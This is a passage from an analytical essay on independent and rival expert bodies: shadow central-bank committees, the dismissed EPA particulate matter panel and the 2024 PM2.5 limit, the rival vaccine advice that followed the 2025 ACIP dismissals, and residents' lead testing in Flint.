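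The study doesn't show that either central bank changed course because of its shadow. The British group's closest thing to a success was quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds. The group proposed it in January 2009 and the Bank announced it in February, but a month is too short for this to be good evidence of influence. The ECB's shadow generally called for government bond purchases before the ECB made them, and it consistently recommended lower rates after the ECB began raising them in April 2011. The ECB reversed those increases before the end of that year, which suggests that the shadow had the better forecast, but the worsening euro crisis is enough to explain the reversal without the shadow's influence.

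Regular votes on a fixed question made this comparison possible. Stable membership helped too, because a committee whose members change constantly has no consistent view to measure. Still, several members served too briefly for Neuenkirch and Siklos to estimate a separate rule for each. They also judged the records of two younger shadow boards, for the central banks of Australia (from 2011) and New Zealand (from 2012), too short to assess.

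### Committees of like-minded economists

The main objection to these committees is that their members think alike. Charles Goodhart, who once sat on the Bank of England's official committee, and David Smith, a member of its shadow committee, both told Neuenkirch and Siklos that some shadow members leaned towards monetarism. Handelsblatt and its shadow committee both favoured looser policy than the ECB's. Most of that committee's members also preferred a different inflation goal, which treated inflation below 2% as seriously as inflation above it. Neuenkirch and Siklos could not separate ideology from such differences in aims. But another shadow committee, run by the Times, largely agreed with the Bank of England on the 18 decisions that researchers compared, so choosing different economists may well have produced a different second opinion.

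The banking committee was open to the same charge. Litan says its members shared a commitment to "market-based finance" and that the vast majority of their statements criticised government policy. But they often disagreed at first about individual statements, and their best-known proposal was demanding for bankers, since it would have set the top capital threshold at 10% when banks' average capital had fallen to about 6%.

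The Shadow Open Market Committee, whose members include three former Fed officials, has put its "core beliefs" in writing since 2015, which is more candid than claiming to have no view. A known bias can make a committee's advice more useful. The British shadow committee usually wanted higher rates than the Bank of England, so its vote for a lower rate deserved more attention than another call for an increase.

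## The dismissed US air pollution panel that met anyway

In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed a panel of experts who were helping to review its legal limit for fine particulate matter, or PM2.5. These airborne particles, smaller than 2.5 micrometres, can cause heart attacks, an irregular heartbeat and worse asthma. Most of the panel met a year later without the EPA and recommended a range of lower limits. In 2024 the EPA chose a limit in the middle of that range, though the panel probably had only a small part in the decision.

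### How the EPA sets the limit

The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency can't weigh costs when setting the limit, though states can consider them when they plan how to meet it. The Court also described particulate matter as harmful at any concentration above zero, so evidence alone can't identify a safe level, and someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

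The federal appeals court ruling *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how the EPA sets air pollution limits. At least every five years, EPA staff assess the latest research and the limits it could support. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews their work and recommends any changes. The EPA's head, the administrator, then proposes a limit, takes public comments and decides. The administrator can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why.

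The annual limit applies to a three-year average. If a monitor records 10.1, 9.2 and 8.6 micrograms per cubic metre in successive years, the average is 9.3, which meets a limit of 12 but not a limit of 9. When an area exceeds the limit, the state has to write a plan to cut its pollution. A separate 24-hour limit covers the worst days. In its last full review, in 2012, the EPA had cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 and left the 24-hour limit at 35, according to an EPA presentation (2019).

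### The panel and its dismissal

The committee's seven members can't cover every relevant field, from epidemiology to atmospheric chemistry, so for four decades the EPA had added a panel of specialists to each review to report to them. The EPA formed the particulate matter panel in November 2015, after a public call for nominations, and the panel began by assessing the plan for the review. On 10 October 2018 the acting administrator, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the panel by press release. The EPA's draft science assessment is dated the same month, so the panel never officially reviewed it.

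The American Lung Association, which criticized the panel's dismissal, reported two official reasons for it: under the Clean Air Act only CASAC could advise the EPA, and the review would go faster without the panel. The first reason was weak because the panel advised CASAC, whose charter allowed such groups. The second was at least consistent with the EPA's plan to finish the review by late 2020.

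That December, 15 former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel sent the committee a 34-page letter, *CASAC Review of EPA's Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter* (2018). Eight of them had sat on the committee itself and two had chaired it. They asked for the panel to be reinstated, for a second draft of the science assessment, and for about two years to do the work. In March 2019, 17 former members complained in a second letter, *Draft CASAC Review of EPA's Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter* (2019), that the EPA and the committee had ignored much of the first. They also noted that all seven committee members had first joined in 2017 or 2018.

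The committee partly agreed with them. It admitted that it lacked the expertise for the review and asked Wheeler to bring the panel back, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on the Draft EPA Policy Assessment of Particulate Matter* (2019), but he refused.

### The October 2019 meeting

Exactly a year after the dismissal, 20 of the experts met for two days as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. One member, Barbara Turpin, said the original panel had 26 members. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the meeting. H. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer and former CASAC chair, led it. John Bachmann, who had helped run earlier reviews inside the EPA, gave policy support.

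The panel copied the official procedure closely. It published an agenda, membership criteria, biographies, and "charge questions", the list of questions an agency normally puts to its advisers. It also published individual comments that members had written beforehand, accepted public comments, and put video of both days online. The panel worked from the two drafts that the official committee was reviewing, the science assessment and a newer policy assessment by EPA staff. Turpin told the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health that the panel had followed the usual open-meeting and ethics rules, although nobody was paid.

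On 22 October the panel sent its advice to Wheeler and the committee, which was due to finalize its own two days later. Goldman (2019), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gave the recommended figures in *The Experts Have Spoken*.

| PM2.5 limit, micrograms per cubic metre | In force in 2019 | Panel's advice, 2019 | EPA decision, 2020 | EPA decision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 12 | 8 to 10 | 12 | 9 |
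| 24-hour | 35 | 25 to 30 | 35 | 35 |

The panel relied mainly on large new studies that linked the particles to early deaths and heart attacks in places that already met the limit. The findings held up across different populations and statistical methods, and human and animal experiments supported them. EPA staff had drafted an argument that Wheeler could use to keep the old limits. The panel called it "specious" because he would have to pick which new studies to believe.

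### From 12 to 9

In November the official committee's draft letter advised Wheeler to keep the limits, as the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Particulate Matter (PM) Standards* (2019) reported. The committee's members did not all agree about the annual limit. The following June, 19 members of the independent panel estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine that pollution at the permitted levels was probably causing tens of thousands of early deaths a year, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Panel*.

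In December 2020 Wheeler kept every limit unchanged. He stressed the uncertainty in the studies and relied on the average pollution level their subjects breathed. Across US studies that used monitors, the mean levels reported by each study averaged 13.5. Because the existing limit of 12 was already lower, he judged it protective enough.

The choice of method strongly affects the limit. Suppose three studies find harm at mean levels of 16, 13 and 10. A limit of 12 looks safe against their average of 13, but an administrator who wants to stay below every level at which researchers have found harm needs a limit under 10.

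President Biden took office in January 2021 and ordered a review of several of his predecessor's environmental decisions, including this one. The EPA announced in June that it would reconsider the limit, and published a supplement to its science assessment in May 2022. CASAC now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. In March 2024 Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, set the limit at 9, just below the lowest mean in the key US studies, which was 9.3.

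### How much did the panel change?

The panel asked for exact numbers, so it is easy to see that it got one of its two main requests. It is harder to show that its advice had any effect, because EPA staff had reached a similar view first. Before the panel issued its advice, E&E News' *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* reported that the staff's September 2019 draft had found the existing limits might be too weak to prevent thousands of early deaths a year. Goldman noted that the panel's ranges were stricter than the staff's, but both supported tightening the limits.

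The change of president mattered far more than the panel's letter. Wheeler had the letter for more than a year and kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Biden's EPA lowered it, and Trump's second administration tried to get rid of the new limit. If Biden had lost, the letter would probably have remained one public comment among many. Once he won, the new administrator could have relied on the EPA staff's conclusions even without the letter.

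New health studies also strengthened the case, including the one that reported 9.3, which came out after the cut-off for the assessment the panel had reviewed. One CASAC member who had supported 12 in the earlier review changed position after seeing the later evidence, which suggests that the studies could persuade people the panel had not.

The best case for the panel's influence is that two of its members later took official posts. Frey joined the EPA in 2021 and went on to lead its research office, whose staff write the science assessments. Lianne Sheppard became chair of CASAC. Both were already qualified for these posts, and Frey had chaired CASAC before, so the new administration might well have picked them even if the panel had never met. Regan also made the decision, and he cited the new studies, the committee's unanimous advice and a reassessment of the older evidence.

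Awkwardly, the former members had advised in 2018 against replacing committee members en masse, yet when the committee backed a lower limit, only two of its seven members remained from the earlier review.

If we treat 9, the middle of the panel's range, as its proposal, the panel's effect depends on what Regan would have chosen without it. If he would have chosen 10, the effect is |9 − 10| − |9 − 9| = 1 microgram. If he would have chosen 9 anyway, it is zero. The second seems more likely, given where the 9.3 figure came from. The panel may have sped up the decision by giving the new administration a finished public review, but the EPA still took almost three years after reopening the question.

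The panel had also hoped that judges would take notice of its work. Several groups sued over the 2020 decision, but the court put the case on hold for more than five years at the request of Biden's EPA, so nobody knows whether the panel's letter would have helped overturn Wheeler's decision.

### The attempt to undo the limit

Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit in 2024. The appeals court had already heard the arguments when Trump's second administration took over and asked for time to review the rule. The EPA first said it would write a replacement. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike the limit down, which would have let it skip the usual public process for changing a rule (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

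The EPA now argued that the law required a "thorough review" of the science before any change, and that the 2022 supplement behind its own revision was too limited to count. The dismissed experts had used the same phrase in 2018, when they warned the agency that its deadline left no time for a thorough review. The EPA had dismissed them to speed up the process.

On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously rejected the EPA's request and the challenges. They held that the thorough review is required only in the five-year cycle, and that the ban on considering costs applies to revising a limit as well as to setting one. They did not hold that 9 was the only reasonable limit. They gave considerable weight to CASAC's unanimous advice but never mentioned the independent panel in their opinion.

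Industry's most interesting scientific argument was that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. In the 2024 rule, the EPA had said that a limit up to 15% to 18% above the study means would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For a study mean of 9.3, that gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. The EPA answered that it also wanted to protect people in the most polluted places, and the court accepted this as a permissible choice.

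On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) argued that the Biden-era EPA had bypassed the review Congress required, and that the rule was restricting investment in critical infrastructure. In July, another federal court had ordered the EPA to name, by 6 February 2027, the areas that breach the limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The EPA began that process in October but said it didn't think the limit should apply. The limit was still in force on 17 November, with no sign that the Supreme Court had acted, according to Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026).

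### What the official procedure gave the panel, and the case against it

The EPA had picked this panel's members through an open call for the same job they later did unofficially, whereas Independent SAGE's members had chosen one another. That made it hard for critics to call the panel unqualified. Other dismissed advisers, such as the US vaccine experts fired in 2025, start with the same advantage.

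Copying the official procedure helped the panel. Because it answered the kind of questions an official panel gets, about the same drafts, anyone could compare its answers with those of CASAC and the EPA's staff. The individual comments showed what each member thought before the group agreed on a text, which Independent SAGE did not allow in the Pollock dispute. The letter arrived in time for CASAC's own meeting. In the terms Cash and colleagues use, the panel did well on credibility, salience and much of legitimacy.

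The independent panel did not have the dismissed panel's legal position. Wheeler had to explain any important departure from CASAC's recommendations, but the independent panel's letter entered the record as a public comment. Health organisations, including the National Environmental Health Association, cited the letter in their own comments on the 2020 proposal, which was probably its main use at the time.

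The EPA objected that the law gives the advisory role to CASAC, and that objection is stronger against the panel after its dismissal than before. If any group of former advisers could claim equal standing with CASAC, an administrator could choose whichever group gave the answer they wanted. The panel never claimed that standing, and it sent its advice to CASAC as well as to Wheeler.

The panel's independence is easier to question. Its host was campaigning against the administration's approach to science, and Goldman urged the public to demand that Wheeler follow the panel. Frey himself said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019) that there was "no way for EPA to spin this otherwise". Experts who were content with the old limit also had less reason to return unpaid, so the panel's consensus may overstate agreement among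 the original 26. But the later official committee, including a member who had once defended the limit of 12, also found unanimously that it was too high.

Other critics disputed the science. The Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, argued that the existing limits gave enough protection. *CEI Comments on EPA's Proposed Review*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that CASAC had advised keeping most of the limits. Gradient (2023), in comments published by the American Petroleum Institute, discussed the studies' statistical models and whether there is a threshold for harm. The former panel members had judged it reasonable to assume that there is none. If there were a threshold above 9, part of the 2024 cut would bring no health benefit, but whether one exists is a scientific question that good procedure cannot settle.

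## Rival vaccine advice in the United States, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the federal government on vaccines. The new committee's main rivals were organisations that already existed, whereas the dismissed air pollution panel had met again on its own. Within a year 29 states and Washington, DC had rejected at least some federal advice on childhood vaccines, and insurers had promised to keep paying for vaccines even if the new committee stopped recommending them. This shift away from federal advice is far better documented than the English schools' use of Independent SAGE's report. It is less clear how much the rival advisers contributed to the shift, because a state or an insurer could keep using the old federal list.

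### Why insurers depend on one committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, since the 1960s. Its working groups review the evidence on a vaccine, then the full committee debates a proposal and votes in public. Members weigh benefits, harms, cost, fairness and practicality, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendation. Each year the CDC publishes a schedule of recommended vaccines for children, with the age for each dose.

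*The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three kinds of vaccine recommendation. A universal recommendation covers every child of a given age who has no medical reason to avoid the vaccine. A risk-based recommendation covers only children in particular danger from the disease. Under "shared clinical decision-making", doctors and parents decide together whether to vaccinate each child.

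Congress has tied payment for vaccines to ACIP's advice, though the committee can't order anyone to follow it. KFF, a nonprofit health research organisation, traced the links in *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States*. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to cover, at no cost to the patient, vaccines that ACIP recommends for routine use and the CDC's director adopts. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, has similar rules. ACIP's power is most direct in the Vaccines for Children programme, because the committee itself draws up the list of vaccines the programme covers. The programme gives free vaccines to children who are uninsured, underinsured, eligible for Medicaid or Native American.

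If the government withdraws a vaccine recommendation altogether, most insurers can start charging patients for the vaccine. If it moves the vaccine to shared decision-making, KFF thinks insurers should still have to pay when a doctor recommends it for a particular child.

### From 17 diseases to 11

Kennedy began changing vaccine advice before he replaced the government's advisers. On 27 May 2025 he announced that the government no longer recommended COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children or healthy pregnant women. The next month he dismissed all 17 members of the committee, to "restore public trust" and remove perceived conflicts of interest, according to TechTarget. All of them had joined under President Biden. In December, Kennedy's new appointees voted to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

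That same month President Trump told health officials to compare the US schedule with those of other rich countries. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the childhood schedule. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule, which federal officials had drawn up without the usual ACIP process.

Kates and Bell (2026) calculated in a KFF brief, *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, that the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination had fallen from 17 to 11. Changes made in 2025 ended the routine recommendations for COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines. The January decision did the same for rotavirus, influenza, hepatitis A and one type of meningococcal vaccine, and cut the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to one dose. Officials removed no vaccine from the schedule, so families could still get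 the six that were no longer routine if a child was at high risk or after talking to a doctor.

### The government's reasons and the replies

Perceived conflicts of interest justify examining each adviser's interests, but Kennedy dismissed all the advisers at once. Federal ethics rules already required members to disclose financial conflicts. The 1972 law on advisory committees requires balanced membership, and a federal judge later found that Kennedy's replacements did not meet that requirement.

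The government justifies the new schedule with an official assessment that compared it with the schedules of 20 "peer" countries. Ten diseases were on every country's list, and the vaccines that stayed routine in the United States protect against those ten plus chickenpox. The comparison shows that a well-run health system can manage with a shorter schedule. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how officials chose the peers, and Reason's *The Feds Won't Certify Safe Vaccines Anymore* (2026) called Denmark, which has a particularly short schedule, an outlier among developed countries.

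The assessment's omissions matter more than its choice of countries. It contained almost nothing about American health care and little about how common the diseases are in the United States, both of which ACIP used to consider. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden reached different decisions on rotavirus vaccine although the disease had been about equally common in all four. Their disagreement helps the government's case a little, because it means that reasonable experts can leave the vaccine out, but it also means that counting countries can't settle whether American babies should get it.

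Officials also argued that people would trust vaccines more if the government recommended fewer and left more to families. The assessment cited a study of declining trust in health care and separate data on falling vaccination rates, but any causal link between them is a guess. AONL's *AMA, Vaccine Integrity Project to independently assess vaccine safety* reported a KFF poll in which only 44% of adults were confident in federal agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines. The government could cite that figure as a reason for its changes and critics could cite it as a result of them, but a single poll isn't enough to show who is right.

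The safety argument is stronger. According to the assessment, manufacturers have too little incentive to study side effects, and a 2013 Institute of Medicine report had called for more research on the safety of the whole schedule. But that gap in research gives no basis for choosing which vaccines to drop. Officials chose the six mostly by looking at other countries, and safety findings about those vaccines played little part.

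### Who supplies the rival advice

CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, launched the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025, two months before Kennedy dismissed the committee. An eight-member steering committee led the project, which started with an unrestricted $240,000 gift from Alumbra, a foundation set up by the philanthropist Christy Walton. The project spent its first months asking which vaccine tasks groups outside government could take on, according to a presentation by the Vaccine Integrity Project (2026).

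The project settled on reviewing evidence. For its first review, researchers pooled the results of 590 studies of vaccines for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a virus that can be dangerous to babies and older people). Twenty-four doctors then examined the results, according to the Star Tribune's *U-led vaccine project seeks to counter federal inaction, misinformation*. They found that the vaccines still protected children, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems. The project has published its search protocols, so other researchers can check which studies it looked for and how.

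In February 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organisation of physicians, joined the project to review the same three vaccines for the coming winter. Unlike the CDC, the partners don't issue recommendations, according to Scientific American. They published the results in the medical journal JAMA in early September. Four medical societies issued their own winter recommendations on the day the review came out, and the review had helped to inform them, according to the AMA's *AMA, Vaccine Integrity Project unveil independent vaccine evidence review*. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four drew on the same review.

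The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) was one of the four. It also issues a complete childhood schedule, as it did before merging its schedule with the CDC's in 1995. The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, called the January cut "dangerous and unnecessary", and the AAP kept recommending the earlier schedule.

California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance, and ten states and New York City formed the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. Both groups chose to follow the AAP, but they aren't shadow bodies because their members are governments.

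Neither the 1972 law nor the ethics rules for federal advisers apply to private groups that advise doctors and states, so the Vaccine Integrity Project and the AAP can choose their own conflict-of-interest rules. The project named its donor from the start, which made it more open than The Citizens was with Independent SAGE. The AAP's critics can point out that paediatricians are paid to give vaccines. A rival group that wants to be more trustworthy than ACIP should accept at least the duties that ACIP had. The project is now studying how to strengthen conflict-of-interest protections in the federal system, and it could apply its ideas to itself first.

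### The states that left

KFF has counted the states that no longer rely on the CDC or ACIP for some or all of their childhood vaccine recommendations. Its totals include Washington, DC.

| Date | States that left | For all childhood vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 22 | 9 |
| 20 January 2026 | 28 | 25 |
| 4 May 2026 | 30 | 27 |
| 30 July 2026 | 30 | 27 |

The January and May figures come from Kates and Bell and from KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), and the July figures from KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). Virginia left in February, after a Democratic governor took office. A court suspended the new federal schedule in March, and the total didn't change from then through the end of July.

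Most of these states said they would follow the AAP, but that doesn't show that the AAP caused them to leave the federal schedule. Nine had left it for all vaccines by September 2025, more than three months before the January cut. Some states relied on the earlier federal recommendations or wrote their own. Since the AAP had kept the earlier schedule, states would have recommended nearly the same vaccines whether they copied the AAP or kept the old CDC list. By the attribution test, the AAP's effect on the content of state policy was small. It did give states a medical authority to cite and a list that it would keep up to date.

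The AAP's advice has more force, and will last longer, where states have written it into their rules. California and New York used to judge medical exemptions from school vaccination partly by ACIP's guidance, and both have replaced it with the AAP's criteria.

### What the insurers promised

In September 2025 AHIP, a trade association whose members insure more than 200 million Americans, promised coverage through the end of 2026 for every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025. This included updated influenza and COVID-19 vaccines. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the insurers had "anticipated and bypassed" Kennedy's new committee.

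The insurers bypassed the new committee by keeping the old committee's list, rather than adopting the AAP's schedule or waiting for the Vaccine Integrity Project. Their pledge is therefore better evidence of distrust in the new committee than of its rivals' influence.

Insurers have since extended the promise by a year. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Blue Cross and Blue Shield Companies Statement on Vaccines* (2026) committed companies that cover one in three Americans to paying for vaccines through 2027. AHIP did the same at the end of May (Recamara, *US insurers back vaccines through 2027 as Trump signs EO on childhood*). Neither has promised anything for 2028. The Blue Cross pledge has conditions, including "program and customer requirements", which may allow exceptions for employers that want a cheaper plan.

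The pledge has cost insurers less than it seems. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* examined seven federal changes and found that only two removed insurers' duty to pay, while three expanded it. Insurers mostly still have to cover a vaccine that is moved to shared decision-making.

Elizabeth Jacobs, an epidemiologist at the University of Arizona, told reporters that insurers had "run the numbers" and knew that treating children with measles in hospital costs far more than vaccinating them. One study put the average cost of a measles case at $104,629. But the government never stopped recommending measles vaccine for all children, so the cost of measles can't explain why insurers would keep paying for the vaccines the government downgraded. Insurers may have made a similar calculation for influenza or rotavirus, or wanted to avoid angry customers.

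Influenza is an example of how much vaccine coverage now relies on improvisation. In an opinion article that CIDRAP's *Still no ACIP quorum, collapsing lawsuits, and vaccine questions answered* summarised in July 2026, Richard Hughes and Will Walters expected coverage to hold that winter. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, has to pay for influenza vaccine under a statute that doesn't mention ACIP. The Vaccines for Children programme could rely on a resolution that ACIP passed in October 2024, and private insurers had renewed their pledge. But pharmacists' authority to give the vaccine and Medicaid's coverage for adults both depended on a current recommendation, which didn't exist. Hughes is also a lawyer for the AAP, so he had some reason to reassure people that they could manage without a working committee.

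A new vaccine would be harder to cover. No state or insurer can add one to the Vaccines for Children list, because Congress gave that power to ACIP. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed unanswered questions, including whether babies should get an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and whether people over 75 need another RSV vaccination. The old federal list doesn't cover those questions. Questions like these are where the Vaccine Integrity Project and the medical societies could most influence what doctors advise, but they can't make anyone pay for the vaccines.

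### The lawsuit and the executive orders

The AAP, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical groups sued Kennedy over the new committee and the changes to vaccine policy. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had ignored the legal requirement for a balanced committee and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside votes the new committee had taken, and suspended the January schedule. The CDC had to return to the May 2025 version.

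This was the AAP's clearest effect on federal policy, and it achieved it by suing. The judge ruled that the government had broken its own rules, without having to decide whether the AAP's schedule was better than the government's. Without a lawsuit the January schedule would have stayed in force, though someone other than the AAP and its partners might have sued.

The ruling also left the country without a working vaccine committee. In April the government appealed the block on the 13 appointees, but not the return to the old schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services filed a notice in May to re-establish the committee, and a new charter issued in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. On 29 May Trump signed an order that called the January assessment a "guiding resource" and told the CDC and ACIP to review it.

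On 10 August, in the executive order *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), he blamed the litigation for the delay and announced his own recommendations, with the same 11 diseases on the universal list. He recommended splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three injections once separate products were available, and giving childhood vaccines at separate visits as far as possible. He also advised states to consider changing their school requirements and told officials to support legal challenges to some state laws.

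The order did not immediately change what insurers have to cover, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). By 21 August no state had changed its policy to match, and at least ten state and local governments had announced their school requirements were staying the same. The order gave health officials 90 days, until 8 November, to present plans for separate vaccines and better safety research.

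The appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The government's lawyer argued that ACIP couldn't meet because the court might block any new members too. Some judges had doubts about Murphy's order. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order didn't explain what legal authority allowed Murphy to block the appointees, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm" the block was meant to address. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings, and a third, due later that month, would probably be cancelled too.

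Writers at CIDRAP argued in July that the government could seat a committee quickly by choosing qualified people through the usual vetting, and that the lack of one was "a choice". CIDRAP runs the Vaccine Integrity Project, so it isn't neutral. Still, the ruling covered 13 named people and didn't forbid new appointments. The government has reason to fear further lawsuits if it wants to appoint similar people, but much less reason if it doesn't. In November the health department was still accepting nominations, with a deadline of 31 December. By early December, news outlets had reported no further ruling.

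### A patchwork along party lines

All 25 jurisdictions with Democratic leaders have left the federal schedule for at least some vaccines, compared with five of the 26 states with Republican governors. Of those five, Nevada, New Hampshire and Vermont left it for all childhood vaccines. Mississippi, one of the most conservative states in the country, and Alaska kept recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

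Since the March ruling, state vaccine advice has differed less than the map suggests, because the CDC schedule has returned to its May 2025 version. But a parent looking for advice in late August could have found the restored CDC schedule, the president's list, the AAP's schedule and perhaps a state health department's. Kates and Bell worried that such disagreement could lower vaccination rates that were already falling.

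The professional societies don't want the arrangement to last. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference in autumn 2026 that the societies' work was "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and that they lacked the resources to replace ACIP.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the split has changed how many children get vaccinated. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) describes a decline that began years earlier. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had been vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella. By 2025–26 the figure was 92.4%, below the roughly 95% needed to stop measles spreading in a community. The share with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a year. When the data came out in August 2026,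 doctors had confirmed 2,777 measles cases that year, compared with 285 in all of 2024.

The changes to federal advice can't explain much of that. These children started school in autumn 2025, before the January cut, and most were due their first measles vaccine around 2021. The federal government still recommended for all children every vaccine in the main kindergarten figures. Political attacks on vaccines may have made parents more wary of all of them, but the kindergarten data can't separate that effect from the earlier trend. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) noted that childhood vaccines were still popular in polls.

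KFF attributes the decline since 2019 entirely to non-medical exemptions, which state laws control. At least nine states have made these exemptions easier to get since 2025. Texas, for example, now lets parents download the form instead of requesting it in writing. Rival advice can keep a vaccine on a state's recommended list, but it has little effect on parents who have already decided to refuse.

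A fair test would compare states that left the federal schedule with states that kept it, measuring uptake of the downgraded vaccines among children born since 2025. The two groups of states already differed in politics and exemption laws, so researchers would also need each state's trend from before the split. The federal government made the comparison harder late in 2025, when it told states that they no longer had to report how many two-year-olds on Medicaid and a related children's programme were up to date with their vaccines.

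## Citizen science that contradicted official measurements

Independent SAGE, the air pollution panel and the Vaccine Integrity Project all judged evidence that other people had collected. That works badly when the official measurements are wrong. Citizen science, research by people who aren't professional scientists, can give outsiders their own data. In 2015 residents of Flint, Michigan, sampled their tap water with help from a university and found far more lead than the official tests had. Within six weeks the city had warned people about the water and gone back to its old supply. Volunteers also measured radiation after Japan's 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, but an effect on policy is much harder to find there.

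### Flint's water and the federal lead test

Until April 2014 Flint, a poor city of nearly 100,000 people, bought treated water from Detroit. Emergency managers appointed by Michigan's governor then switched the city to water from the Flint River, expecting to save about $5 million over two years, according to Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint’s deceptive water data*. Detroit added a phosphate that coats pipes and slows corrosion. Flint's plant added no corrosion inhibitor, and the river water was more corrosive, so lead from old pipes and solder got into the drinking water. Lead can permanently harm children's development.

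Under a federal rule from 1991, a city has to test taps in the homes most likely to have lead in their water. At least half of those homes should be connected to the water main by a lead pipe, called a lead service line. The city has to act if the 90th percentile of the results is above 15 parts per billion (ppb), meaning that more than one in ten of the tested homes is over that level. Meeting the limit doesn't make the water safe, because no amount of lead is safe.

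Michigan's environment department, which enforced the rule, told Flint to test its water for two six-month periods before deciding whether it needed corrosion control, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018). The EPA's regional office thought the law required the treatment to continue without a break. Flint passed both times, with official results of 6 ppb for the second half of 2014 and 11 ppb for the first half of 2015.

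LeeAnne Walters, a Flint resident, had orange tap water. The city measured 104 ppb of lead in it in February 2015 and 397 ppb in March. Officials blamed her plumbing, although her pipes were plastic. Miguel Del Toral, an EPA scientist, investigated and warned in June that the city's sampling method would miss lead. A state spokesman called his report the work of a "rogue employee" and said people in Flint could "relax". Del Toral helped put Walters in touch with Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech engineer who had spent years investigating lead in Washington, DC's water. Edwards measured 13,200 ppb in her water, more than twice the level that counts as hazardous waste.

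### How residents tested their taps

Pieper, Martin and colleagues describe the residents' study in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, which Walters co-wrote. Virginia Tech prepared 300 kits in August 2015. Walters led a team of residents who handed them out and delivered some to people without transport. The researchers had hoped to get 75 back and received 277, of which 268 were valid. The city had collected only 71 samples in its latest round.

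Each household left a tap unused for at least six hours, then filled a one-litre bottle at normal flow to catch water that had been sitting in the pipes. The household ran the tap for 45 seconds and filled a second bottle, then ran it for another two minutes and filled a third, to measure how fast the lead cleared. Residents expected officials to accuse them of tampering, so they had each homeowner seal and sign the kit. In the laboratory, the researchers checked their instrument with samples of known concentration every 10 to 15 measurements.

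The team had no records of which homes had lead pipes, so it couldn't pick the riskiest ones as the federal rule requires. It decided in advance to apply a stricter test to its ordinary mix of homes, and would count it as a problem if more than 10% of them had over 5 ppb of lead. *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015), on the team's Flint Water Study website, reported that 40% of the first 252 kits were over 5 ppb. The 90th percentile was 25.2 ppb for those kits and 26.8 ppb once all the kits had arrived.

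| | Official test, January to June 2015 | Residents' test, August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples counted | 69 | 268 |
| Homes with lead service lines | 10% | 12% |
| Households told to flush the tap before the six-hour wait | Yes | No |
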